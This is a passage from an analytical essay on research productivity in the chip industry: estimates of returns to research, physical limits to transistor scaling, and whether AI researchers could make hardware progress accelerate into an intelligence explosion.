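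A similar problem affects the wage series. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so pay for a graduate of constant ability may have risen faster than average graduate pay. In that case, the study divides spending by too low a wage in later years and overstates how much research effort grew. Bloom and colleagues tested this by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth, and separately by replacing wages with GDP per person. Research productivity then fell 5.8% or 5.6% a year instead of 6.8%, which raises r to about 6.

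The same arithmetic applies to any decline in researcher quality that wages miss. A hidden decline of 1% a year, which would leave the average researcher about a third less able after 43 years, also raises r to about 6. The fourfold decline the critics imagine is about 3.2% a year and would raise r to nearly 10. Only a very large decline would substantially change the results, and it would make the returns look better.

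The economics blog Nintil argues that an influx of less productive scientists into universities, a common explanation for falling research productivity, cannot explain the chip result because the study counts only research in industry.

### Ideas or the companies that use them

Some critics of the wider claim argue that researchers find ideas as easily as ever but that companies get less growth from them, for example because markets have become less competitive. This could explain much of the poor result for the US economy, where the measure of progress is productivity growth. If so, the economy-wide r of about 0.3 understates the returns to research itself.

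The argument has less force for chips, because the study measures progress in the technology directly. The number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on how many chips its maker sells. Companies could still have wasted a growing share of their research budgets. Bloom and colleagues suggest that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research, which protects their market position. If so, the research that improved chips grew by less than 6.8% a year, and its r was higher than 5.

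### Research outside the counted firms

Chip companies also benefit from research done elsewhere. Progress in materials science, for example, can improve chips even if no semiconductor firm paid for it. Bloom and colleagues point out that such spillovers raise measured research productivity, so spillovers cannot easily explain why it fell. In their January 2017 draft, they mention one exception, that outside research may have contributed more in the 1970s than later, but they knew of no evidence for this.

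The effect on r depends on how fast the outside research that the study does not count grew. If it grew more slowly than the firms' own research, total research effort rose less than 18-fold and r is above 5. If it grew faster, for instance because chip progress relied more and more on outside advances in software, optics and materials, r is below 5. Of all the objections to the research count, this one could most easily lower r.

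Spillovers also reduce the return when only some of the research expands. The 5.1 doublings of transistor counts came with a doubling of the counted firms' research, but outside research was presumably growing too. Suppose that the two grew at the same rate, and that doubling outside research alone would have done a third as much as doubling both. If the firms doubled their research while outside research stayed constant, they would get about 3.4 doublings instead of 5.1. That is still a high return, but the difference is a reason not to apply the historical r directly to an expansion only inside chip companies.

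## The same returns with human and with AI researchers

The estimate that r is about 5 comes from an industry with human researchers. Better chips did not produce more engineers, so companies had to hire each extra researcher. If AI systems did the research, better chips would directly increase the number of researchers. Solving the idea production function for each kind of workforce, with the same λ and β, shows how much this difference matters.

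### A fixed human workforce

Suppose chip companies stop adding researchers while the technology is growing at 35% a year, its historical rate. Set the technology's starting level A to 1 and measure time t in years. The solution is then

A = (1 + 0.35 · β · t)^(1/β)

With β at 0.2, this becomes (1 + 0.07t)^5. The first doubling takes 2.1 years, the second 2.4 and the third 2.8, each 15% longer than the one before. The growth rate halves in about 14 years, and the next halving takes another 29.

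This is a slowdown, and it is severe over long periods. A workforce frozen at its 1971 size would have achieved about 10 doublings by 2014, while the growing workforce achieved 21.5. Ignoring physical limits, a fixed number of people could still make chips a million times better, but it would take them more than 200 years.

If λ is one, the diminishing returns in chip research mean that each doubling takes about 15% more researcher-years than the last, whether a small team does the work slowly or a large one does it quickly. The 15% comes from 2^β, which is 2^0.2 or about 1.15.

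### When the workforce stops growing or shrinks

The strongest argument for a stall concerns the supply of researchers. Research effort is spending divided by wages, and spending is some share of national income. Wages tend to rise with income per person, so national income divided by wages is roughly proportional to the number of workers. Over the long run, then

research effort ∝ (share of income spent on research) × (population)

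The 6.8% annual growth in research effort behind Moore's law came mostly from a rising share of the population working in research. That share cannot exceed 100%, and in practice it would stop rising far below that. Research effort could then grow only as fast as the population.

But the limit on the share of workers in chip research does not by itself imply a slowdown soon. Suppose, for illustration, that chip research used one worker in a thousand and society would tolerate one in twenty. Effort could then keep growing at 6.8% a year for 57 years. Finding that many capable engineers would be hard, though, and companies might decide much earlier that the next doubling isn't worth the price.

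Once the share stops rising, the steady growth rate is r times the population growth rate. With an r of 5 and a population growing by 1% a year, chips would improve by 5% a year and double about every 14 years. If the population stopped growing, progress would follow the fixed-workforce path above.

A falling population is worse. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, points out that women in high-income countries have 1.7 children on average, while a stable population needs slightly more than two. The rate is also 1.7 in China, and it is 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Jones puts a shrinking population into the same idea production function. If research effort falls at a constant rate η and the technology initially grows at rate g, the technology approaches a ceiling:

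final level of A = (starting level) × (1 + β·g / (λ·η))^(1/β)

Because returns to research are poor in the economy as a whole, Jones finds that with productivity growing by 1% a year and the population shrinking by 1%, incomes would end up only 60% to 90% higher than today. Living standards would stagnate as humanity gradually vanished, an outcome he calls the "Empty Planet".

The same formula gives a much higher ceiling for chips. With β at 0.2, λ at one, initial growth of 35% and a workforce shrinking by 1% a year, the ceiling is 8^5, or about 33,000 times the starting level. That is 15 doublings, as many as Moore's law delivered in 30 years. The first half of these doublings would take about 30 years, and the fifteenth would never be quite complete. Over the first two decades, the shrinking workforce would do nearly as well as a fixed one, with a 60-fold gain compared with 80-fold.

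Growth stalls here because the number of researchers keeps falling, not because of diminishing returns. Jones shows that growth also ends if β is zero, because a vanishing workforce eventually finds almost nothing new. Diminishing returns lower the ceiling for chips from about 50 doublings at a β of zero to 15.

An industry could also lose its researchers much faster than a country loses its people. If companies cut chip research by 10% a year because customers would no longer pay for it, the ceiling would be 14 times the starting level, or fewer than four doublings. Loss of funding could therefore stall progress sooner than low birth rates.

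Jones does not present his result as a forecast. He notes that AI could improve the production of ideas enough to keep living standards rising even as the population declines.

### Whether exponential growth is a fair standard

Calling the fixed-workforce path a slowdown assumes that chips should improve by the same percentage every year, which the economist Brad DeLong finds odd. His short post *Must-Read* (DeLong, 2017) responds to an early draft by Bloom and colleagues that put the rise in researchers at 25-fold. He counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. Researchers in 2017 were therefore trying to go from 32 million times the original density to 64 million, while their predecessors only had to go from one to two. DeLong is not surprised that the harder task needed 25 times as many people. He thinks economists treat exponential growth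 as the default partly because exponential models are easy to write down.

He has a good case for chips. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate halves in 14 years, but chips are then 32 times better, so the absolute gain each year is 16 times larger than at the start. The absolute gain grows over time whenever β is below one. In the economy as a whole, where β is around 3, a fixed number of researchers would achieve smaller gains each year even in absolute terms, so returns diminish by either measure.

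The objection also doesn't make the returns look worse. Dividing DeLong's 25 doublings by the 4.6 doublings in a 25-fold rise gives an r of 5.4.

Whitfill and colleagues found that gains in time horizon depend on doublings of compute, so percentages are still the more useful measure for AI. If the chip industry added more transistors every year but took longer to achieve each doubling, AI progress would still slow.

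### Shulman's argument

Shulman drew the opposite conclusion from the study by Bloom and colleagues. In his 2023 interview with Patel, he compared a million-fold gain in computing per dollar with the 18-fold rise in the labour needed to achieve it. Computing per dollar therefore doubled more than four times for each doubling of labour. His million-fold figure is approximate, but the result is consistent with the estimates of r from the chip data.

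He then asked what would have happened if the computers had been doing the research. If an AI system can do a chip engineer's job, twice as much computing per dollar pays for twice as many engineers on the same budget. The next doubling takes only about 15% more researcher-years than the last, so most of the extra labour is left over to make it arrive sooner. Over the whole period, the supply of researchers would have grown a million-fold, while the number needed to keep up the industry's pace grew 18-fold. The industry would have had about 55,000 times as much labour as it needed to keep up that pace.

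In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he related this to standard growth models. These usually treat the number of workers as roughly fixed in the short run, while investors can add machines and factories until the returns fall too low. Labour is normally the bottleneck, but AI would let investors accumulate it like any other capital.

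Chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades, but progress did not accelerate, because engineers still had to do everything computers could not, and the number of engineers did not depend on how good the chips were. In a similar argument about the economy, Shulman says that computers could do only a small portion of the tasks people do. He estimates that doubling the amount of computing historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, and he expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI becomes able to replace people.

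### The condition for acceleration

Assume that AI systems do all the research on a fixed budget, so that research effort is proportional to the technology: S = c · A, where c is a constant. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = δ · (c·A)^λ · A^(−β) = δ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

As the technology improves, the extra researchers push the growth rate up with strength λ, and the increasing difficulty pushes it down with strength β. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β (that is, if r is larger than one), stays constant if they are equal, and falls if β is larger.

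Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same result for AI efficiency. He writes it in terms of the absolute rate of improvement, which is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), and calls the whole exponent r. His r is not the same quantity as λ/β, but it exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does.

The same equation implies that each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With a fixed human workforce, the factor is 2^β, because no new researchers offset the growing difficulty of research. The table compares the two workforces for three sets of parameters. Growth starts at 35% a year in every case, so the AI workforce is initially only as productive as the human one it replaces.

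| | λ = 1, β = 0.2 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.1 | λ = 1, β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Fixed human workforce: length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.15 | 1.07 | 2.38 |
| Fixed human workforce: time for ten doublings | 43 years | 29 years | 13,000 years |
| AI workforce: length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| AI workforce: time for ten doublings | 3.6 years | 6.7 years | 53 years |

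If growth stayed at 35%, ten doublings would take about 20 years. In the first two columns, the human workforce takes longer than that and the AI workforce takes less, although both have the same parameters.

Those two columns also have the same r, yet ten doublings with AI researchers take nearly twice as long when λ is 0.5. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly this happens depends on the difference between them.

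For chips, uncertainty about λ therefore matters more than uncertainty about r. If λ is one, raising r from 3.4 to 7.3, the full range of industry-wide estimates, lowers the factor for successive doublings only from 0.61 to 0.55. Halving λ from one while keeping r at 5 raises the factor from 0.57 to 0.76.

An r below one rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but the last column shows that it still allows a great deal of progress. Progress slows, because each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, but the AI workforce still completes in 53 years what would take a fixed human workforce 13,000 years.

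The starting size of the workforce matters too. Shulman imagines replacing more than 10,000 chip designers with the equivalent of a million. If AI raised research effort even tenfold at the outset, ten doublings in the last column would take only about five years. Without such a jump, they would take longer in the middle column, even though progress there accelerates. So a large one-time increase in researchers can produce a burst of progress that later fades. Its first few years could be hard to distinguish from the start of a lasting acceleration.

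### How the argument developed

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that this does not follow, because diminishing returns or bottlenecks could stop the process. In the last column of the table, for example, machines do all the research and keep building better machines, but progress still slows.

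Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, applied the idea to Moore's law in 1985. In his model, as Ord describes it, AI researchers work twice as fast each time computing speed doubles. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. In the idea production function, this is the case where λ is one and β is zero. With a β of 0.2, each doubling would take 0.57 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.5 times, so the diminishing returns in the chip record would barely have altered Solomonoff's result. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, developed more general versions in 1999 and 2003. He found that AI researchers could produce an explosion even if computing speed did not grow exponentially under human researchers.

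In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", reframed the question as one about returns. He asked how much additional cognitive work one gets by reinvesting cognitive work in better hardware and software. Shulman did his first calculation around the same time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Shulman used data mainly from Intel and other large chipmakers. Bloom and colleagues later provided a more complete record.

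Cunningham and colleagues give a general form of the condition that also covers cases in which AI does only part of the work. They ask by what percentage the absolute rate of improvement rises when the technology gets 1% better, counting every route by which better technology speeds up research. If the total exceeds 1%, the technology's growth rate rises by itself. At exactly 1%, growth stays exponential, and below 1% the growth rate falls towards zero. One route is the direct effect of earlier discoveries on later ones, which contributes (1 − β)%. The other runs through AI labour, and its contribution is the product of the strengths of the links along that route. If research effort rises in proportion to the technology, this contribution is λ%, and the total exceeds 1% when λ is larger than β.

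The multiplication still applies if better chips increase research effort less than proportionally. If a 1% improvement in chips raises effort by θ%, the AI route contributes λ·θ, and growth accelerates when θ · r is greater than one. With an r of 5, θ only has to exceed 0.2, which means each doubling of chip performance has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. With an r of 1.2, the threshold is about 78%. When returns are high, growth can therefore accelerate even if AI is a very imperfect source of labour, provided that θ does not fall as the technology advances.

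### What the condition takes for granted

The calculation with S = c · A assumes that AI systems can fully substitute for researchers, so that enough of them can do anything a research team can. Tadepalli objects that on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early language models. That is plainly doubtful. The objection applies less to Shulman's version of the argument, because the chip calculation starts with AI systems that can already do the engineers' jobs and then adds more of them. But the condition is therefore of little use before AI reaches that level, except in the weaker form with θ.

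The calculation also assumes that every AI researcher moves to the newest chips at once, but most AI systems would run on chips that companies had bought earlier. Shulman points out that a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, while a software improvement can apply immediately to every chip already in use. He therefore expects software to lead an intelligence explosion. In the first column of the table, all ten doublings take less time than many companies keep a server. If the AI researchers always ran on two-year-old chips, progress would still accelerate, but the same ten doublings would take a little over six years.

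Delays also remove the infinities from the equations. Without any delay, the AI workforce in the first column would reach infinite performance after 3.57 years. Ord shows that this unrealistic result depends on the generation time, which is the time needed for one trip around the feedback loop, shrinking towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum, the technology can still grow faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date. If each trip also improves the technology by no more than a fixed percentage, growth settles at a constant rate. For example, a chip industry that needed at least six months to bring out each new generation, and doubled performance each time, would level off at a fourfold improvement every year, compared with the historical 41%.

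The minimum time is likely to be longer for hardware than for software. Ord's examples range from seconds for changes to the software around an AI model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced lithography. But Shulman argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that ASML and TSMC expand chip production more slowly than they could because they fear a fall in demand and need time to recruit and train skilled staff. Very high returns on new chips would ease that fear, and abundant AI engineers would reduce the need to recruit and train people. Shulman doesn't quantify how much faster the companies could then build, so the minimum is hard to estimate.

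Another assumption is that only labour limits research. Shulman accepted in the interview with Patel that other inputs would eventually become a bottleneck. Chip research needs experiments, factories and expensive machines, and a thousand times as many engineers sharing the same equipment would not make progress a thousand times as fast. In the equation, such a bottleneck lowers θ. Once θ falls below 0.2, even an r of 5 does not produce acceleration.

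Finally, r has to stay above one as the technology improves, so it could fall from its historical value of 5 by up to about four-fifths without changing the conclusion. Shulman said in 2023 that returns were probably a bit lower than in the historical data as Moore's law neared its end, but by less than one might think, because research effort was also growing more slowly. Physical limits could still eventually push r below one, and then the progress of even an enormous AI workforce would fade. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can never settle whether growth will keep accelerating, since returns may be different at levels of the technology that nobody has reached.

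Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 65% that better chip technology alone would be enough to sustain accelerating progress. If the chip record were a reliable guide and the assumptions above were safe, the figure should be near 100%, because none of the industry-wide estimates of r is close to one. To me, 65% seems reasonable only if it reflects doubt about those assumptions.

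## Whether past chip returns will hold near physical limits

The r of about 5 is an average over four decades in which chipmakers improved chips largely by shrinking transistors. Shrinking has become much harder, so the next doubling may need far more research than past ones did. How much more depends on the measure, because progress in transistor density, energy efficiency and price-performance has slowed by very different amounts.

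### Transistor density has slowed sharply

Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, has spent a couple of years building a processor database with colleagues at MIT. His October 2026 graph shows the average number of transistors on central processing units, the general-purpose chips in most computers, for each year from 1975 to 2025. He compares these averages with a line that doubles every two years to show the slowdown.

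Transistor counts on AI chips have grown faster, but partly because the chips got bigger. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Its successor has 208 billion, but it joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, each with only 30% more transistors than the H100.

Transistor density shows the slowdown better. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports that density rose by about 50% a year between 1998 and 2010 and much more slowly afterwards. Chipmakers now introduce a new manufacturing generation about every three years instead of every two, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

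Imec is a Belgian research institute that develops manufacturing technology with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and ASML. Its roadmap gives two dimensions for each future generation: the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and the height of the standard cells from which designers assemble circuits. The industry uses the product of these two dimensions, an area, as a rough guide to density. Generation names such as A10 (ten angstroms, or one nanometre) do not correspond to the size of anything on the chip.

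| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing × cell height (nanometres) | Density gain over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 × 132 | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 | 22% |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 | 26% |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 | 23% |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 | 25% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 | 38% |

Together these steps make chips about 3.2 times as dense by 2038. That is 10% a year, or a doubling every seven years. At the pace of Moore's law, density would have risen 64-fold over the same 12 years.

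Even this progress depends on a new kind of transistor. Gate spacing stops shrinking at A10, and from A7 imec expects chipmakers to stack a circuit's two types of transistor instead of placing them side by side. Intel's experiments with stacking shrank logic circuits by 30% to 50%, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*. But imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* acknowledges that the industry is concerned about whether the first version of this design can be extended to later generations.

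An earlier 2026 version of the roadmap, which DonanımHaber describes, runs to 2046 and puts A3 in 2040. It projects that density will rise 10- to 12-fold in total, or about 13% a year, if stacking and closer coordination between design and manufacturing work as hoped.

If research effort kept growing at its historical 6.8% a year, these forecasts imply that r for density would fall by roughly two-thirds. Density growth of 10% a year would give an r of about 1.4, and growth of 13% would give about 1.8.

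### Performance for AI has kept improving

The measures that matter more for AI look much better. Gains in energy efficiency have slowed, but less than gains in density. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites earlier findings that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. AI chips have improved faster than computers in general, doubling their energy efficiency every two years according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024).

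Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI chips on 16-bit calculations doubles at that rate. Memory has improved more slowly, taking about four years to double according to a 2023 Epoch AI study copied on Longterm Wiki, so chips increasingly wait for data.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1998–2010 | about 50% |
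| Transistor density (imec roadmap) | 2026–2038 | 10% |
| Energy efficiency, computers in general | 1946–2000 | 59% |
| Energy efficiency, computers in general | since 2000 | 29% |
| Energy efficiency, leading AI chips | up to 2024 | 40% |
| Speed, AI chips | recent trend | 36% |
| Memory, AI chips | up to 2023 | 19% |
| Price-performance, AI chips | since the early 2010s | 32% |
| Price-performance, AI chips | since 2023 | 49% |

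Gains in price-performance have not slowed. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100 from 2016 with its recent GB300, which costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but performs roughly 200 times as well. The newer chip is therefore 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of nearly 50% a year over nine years.

AI chips could improve faster than their transistors because designers specialised them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points to circuits built for neural network arithmetic and to number formats with fewer bits, and describes specialisation as a route to further progress "at least temporarily".

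The gains from using shorter numbers will run out. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy needed to multiply two numbers rises with the square of their length, so a 4-bit multiplication needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Nvidia's newest chips already support 4-bit numbers, and a number can't be shorter than one bit. Epoch AI's measure partly corrects for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers, but it still counts any speedup that is more than proportional to the reduction in length. Some of the recent 49% therefore comes from shortening numbers, which designers cannot do many more times.

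### Estimating r from recent data

*GATE*, a model of AI and the economy by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), provides the most direct recent estimate. It puts r for hardware at about 5.2 between 2006 and 2022, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, based partly on the research spending of Intel, AMD, Nvidia and ASML. On this evidence, returns in price-performance had not fallen by 2022, although growth in density had been slowing for a decade.

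A rough calculation can extend this to more recent years. The table gives the research spending that five leading companies reported, in billions of dollars. Nvidia's figures are for the fiscal years that ended in January 2023 and January 2025.

| Company | Main role | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | design | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| AMD | design | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Intel | design and manufacturing | 17.5 | 16.5 |
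| TSMC | manufacturing | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| ASML | equipment | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Total | | 38.7 | 47.0 |

Total spending rose by 21%, or 9.7% a year, continuously compounded. If wages of skilled workers rose by 4% a year, research effort grew by 5.7%. Price-performance has grown by 40% a year since 2023 on the same compounding (the equivalent of 49% from one year to the next), so

r = 40% / 5.7% ≈ 7

With the slower trend since the early 2010s, 28% a year continuously compounded, r is about 5.

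But Intel accounts for much of this result. Its budget fell while the others grew, and it contributed little to the AI chips whose progress the calculation measures. With Intel excluded, research effort grew by about 14% a year, and r falls to 2.8 on the recent trend and 2.0 on the longer one.

The calculation has other weaknesses, and they do not all bias the estimate in the same direction. Two years is a short period, and chips sold in 2024 came from research that companies paid for years earlier. If spending has recently sped up, its results have yet to appear, and the estimate is too low. The calculation also leaves out memory makers and the chip teams at Google and Amazon, while Nvidia's budget pays for a great deal of software as well as chips. Price-performance also depends on prices as well as technology. According to Epoch AI's figures, the H100 delivered 25% more performance per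 dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, solely because its inflation-adjusted price fell.

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman noted that slower growth in research effort had kept r from falling much, but the AI boom may have sped up that growth. Nvidia's research spending rose by more than three-quarters in two years, so chips will have to improve faster than before to keep r where it was.

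Forethought also starts from an r of about 5. Human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs to hardware research, and the rest is equipment and other inputs, so doubling only the thinking lowers r to about 3. Forethought then doubles this to 6, because better chips can be used to train more capable AI researchers as well as to run more of them. Finally, it lowers the figure to about 4 because the easiest ideas have already been found, with a further reduction to account for experts who think the current technology is near its limits.

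The doubling from 3 to 6 concerns how much AI labour better chips provide, which is a separate step. Without that doubling, the same adjustments for lost inputs and easy ideas give an r of about 2 for human thinking alone.

A value between 2 and 5 for price-performance therefore seems most plausible today. It could be lower for manufacturing, where density gains are slowing, and higher for chip design.

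### What stands in the way

Silicon atoms set the smallest possible size of a transistor. The repeating unit of a silicon crystal is about 0.5 nanometres wide. Ho and colleagues report estimates of the narrowest workable gate that range from this width to about 3 nanometres, and a whole transistor is typically about five times as wide as its gate. Today's gates are around 48 nanometres apart, so transistors can still shrink somewhat before they reach the atomic limit, though chipmakers will probably meet other obstacles first.

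Heat is the most important limit. For decades, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so a chip of a given size could hold more of them without getting hotter. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, lists this relationship, known as Dennard's law, among those that have ended. Stacking layers of transistors makes overheating worse because it packs more transistors under the same surface and makes it harder for heat to escape.

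Much of the heat now comes from wires. Every time a signal changes, the chip charges or discharges a wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues found that a wire of a given length takes about as much charge as it did in 2007. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would nearly halve the energy. But at very low voltages, transistors leak current when they are supposed to be off, and ones become hard to tell from zeros.

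Printing finer patterns also requires new machines. ASML's latest lithography machines, called High NA, print smaller features by collecting light over a wider angle. Imec reports that its joint laboratory with ASML has shown these machines can support the A10 generation. Chipmakers may need another type, called Hyper NA, for the A3 generation, according to Tom's Hardware.

Warnings about such obstacles have sometimes been wrong. In the early 2000s, an industry roadmap projected that leaking current would account for most of a processor's power use by the end of the decade. Instead, engineers raised the transistor's channel into a fin that the gate could wrap around, which cut leakage by orders of magnitude. A forecast based only on known designs would not have included this improvement.

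### How many doublings are left

Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient present transistor technology could become. They set a plausible range for each quantity that affects energy use, such as voltage and the number of transistors that switch per operation, and repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. Their central estimate is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, or nearly eight doublings. They are uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly five to ten doublings.

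If chips improve by 40% a year, they would reach the limit in the central estimate 16 years after the H100's introduction, around 2038. The calculation covers digital chips that store information as electric charge and lose the charge's energy as heat. It excludes analog and optical computing and chips that calculate inside their memory, so the limit applies only to the current technology.

Today's chips are far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, which would allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, leaving a gap of about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or nearly 22 doublings. *Media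 Monitor* puts the gap at under six orders of magnitude, or fewer than 20 doublings.

Practical chips could not reach this minimum, because random heat would constantly flip their bits. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, which would use up three to seven of the 22 doublings.

Reversible computers could in principle pass Landauer's limit by not erasing information. A conventional computer that adds 3 and 5 keeps the 8 and discards the original numbers. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed keeping enough information to run the calculation backwards after copying the answer, which would recover the energy, as the magazine Works in Progress explains. Chipmakers would have to redesign their circuits substantially to build such computers.

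Price-performance can improve more than energy efficiency does as long as electricity is a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity for five years of use at about $3,000. If chips became free, customers would still pay for electricity, so the total cost could fall only 11-fold without better efficiency. With the 207-fold gain in efficiency as well, the cost of an operation could fall about 2,200-fold, which is 11 doublings of price-performance. Chips will never be free, so 11 doublings is a generous upper limit for present technology at constant electricity prices.

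### How a ceiling ends acceleration

The idea production function has no ceiling. In *GATE*, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues add one by multiplying the growth rate by the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in doublings:

growth rate of A = δ · S^λ · A^(−β) · (doublings left now / doublings left at the start)

With half of the doublings left, the technology grows half as fast as it otherwise would. The closer it gets, the larger the share of the remaining distance each improvement uses up. If d doublings are left, a 1% improvement lowers the growth rate by an extra 1.44/d percent, on top of the usual β percent. The effective returns are therefore

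r = λ / (β + 1.44/d)

The table applies this to two sets of parameters that both give an r of 5 far from the ceiling.

| Doublings left | r if λ = 1 and β = 0.2 | r if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 5 | 5 |
| 22 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 7.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Suppose AI systems take over all chip research with 7.7 doublings left, and their number grows in proportion to chip performance. If λ is 1, progress accelerates for about six doublings, and the growth rate peaks at six times its starting value. The growth rate then falls because r has dropped below 1. If λ is 0.5, progress accelerates for about four doublings, and the growth rate rises by less than half.

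Growth can therefore keep accelerating until the ceiling is quite close. Forethought describes accelerating growth as always one part of an S-shaped curve. But the formula is a convenient assumption, and a real ceiling could begin to matter earlier or later. Under a simpler rule, r falls in a straight line from 5 to zero over the 7.7 doublings. The result is similar, with r falling below one when about 1.5 doublings are left.

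If chipmakers found a successor to the present technology, the physical limits would be further away. With 22 doublings left, progress under the first parameters would accelerate for about 20 of them, and the growth rate would rise several thousand-fold. No factory could keep up with that, so production delays would limit progress long before physics did.

### Work that more researchers cannot hurry

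A new manufacturing process has to be tested on real silicon. A wafer, the disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, typically takes around three months to go through all the steps of an advanced process. Engineers can test many variations side by side, and they can test single steps more quickly. But if each full test depends on the results of the last, they can run only about four a year. A process that needed 12 such rounds would take about three years, however many researchers studied the results.

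AI researchers could still help by choosing better experiments or simulating some of them. If they cut the number of rounds from 12 to six, the process would be ready in half the time. Beyond some point, though, extra researchers would mostly wait for wafers, which corresponds to a low λ in the equation.

New processes also need factories, which take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to a 2021 study cited in *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues). The equipment comes from a few suppliers that cannot expand quickly. *GATE* represents this constraint with a cost of expansion that rises steeply. When capacity is already growing fast, doubling the pace of expansion more than quadruples the cost.

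Once the factory is running, better chips still have to replace or outnumber the old ones. Suppose a new generation doubles performance per dollar and the installed stock loses 30% of its capacity a year to wear and obsolescence, the rate used in *GATE*. If spending stays flat, total capacity takes 2.3 years to gain half of the benefit. If spending grows 1.68-fold a year, as it has recently, this takes only about ten months because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. Fast investment shortens one of the delays but puts more pressure on the factories.

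These delays add up to several years for a new manufacturing process. A new chip design for an existing process avoids most of them because it needs no new factory or machines. In the interview with Patel, Shulman therefore expected that a vastly larger design workforce would quickly find the improvements available on TSMC's existing processes.

### What AI does in chip design

The best-known example of AI in chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory, on the silicon. The arrangement affects wire length, and therefore the chip's speed and power use. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) describes training the system by trial and error, with rewards for good layouts. It reports that in under six hours the system produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Google has used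 AlphaChip for several generations of its AI chips.

Other researchers disputed how much better it was than existing tools. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and found that an older search technique and commercial software generally did better. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at the software company Synopsys, made similar criticisms in 2024 and also alleged errors in the original study's conduct and reporting.

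Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the 2023 comparison was unfair because Cheng and colleagues had not trained the system on other chips beforehand, which the method depends on, and had given it much less computing power. The objection is partly convincing, since a system that learns from experience should do worse without any. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is also evidence that it is useful, although outsiders cannot compare Google's chips with the ones it would have made without AlphaChip.

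Layout is only one step in a long design process, which limits how much the dispute matters for r. Even with perfect layouts, engineers would still have to decide what the chip should do, check that it works and develop the manufacturing process. Language models have since taken on some of the other design work. One of them, ChipNeMo, which Nvidia described in 2023, answered engineers' questions, wrote scripts for design software and summarised bug reports. These tools make engineers more productive but do not replace them.

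More capable AI designers would still have plenty to work on if transistors stopped shrinking. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can perform at a time. If a third of them serve such operations, that is about ten times as many as a bare multiplication circuit needs. Some of the excess is unavoidable, because a chip also has to move data, coordinate its parts and correct errors. Removing all of it would yield just over three doublings, and designers could pursue those gains without waiting for a new factory.

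## Returns to research effort in AI software

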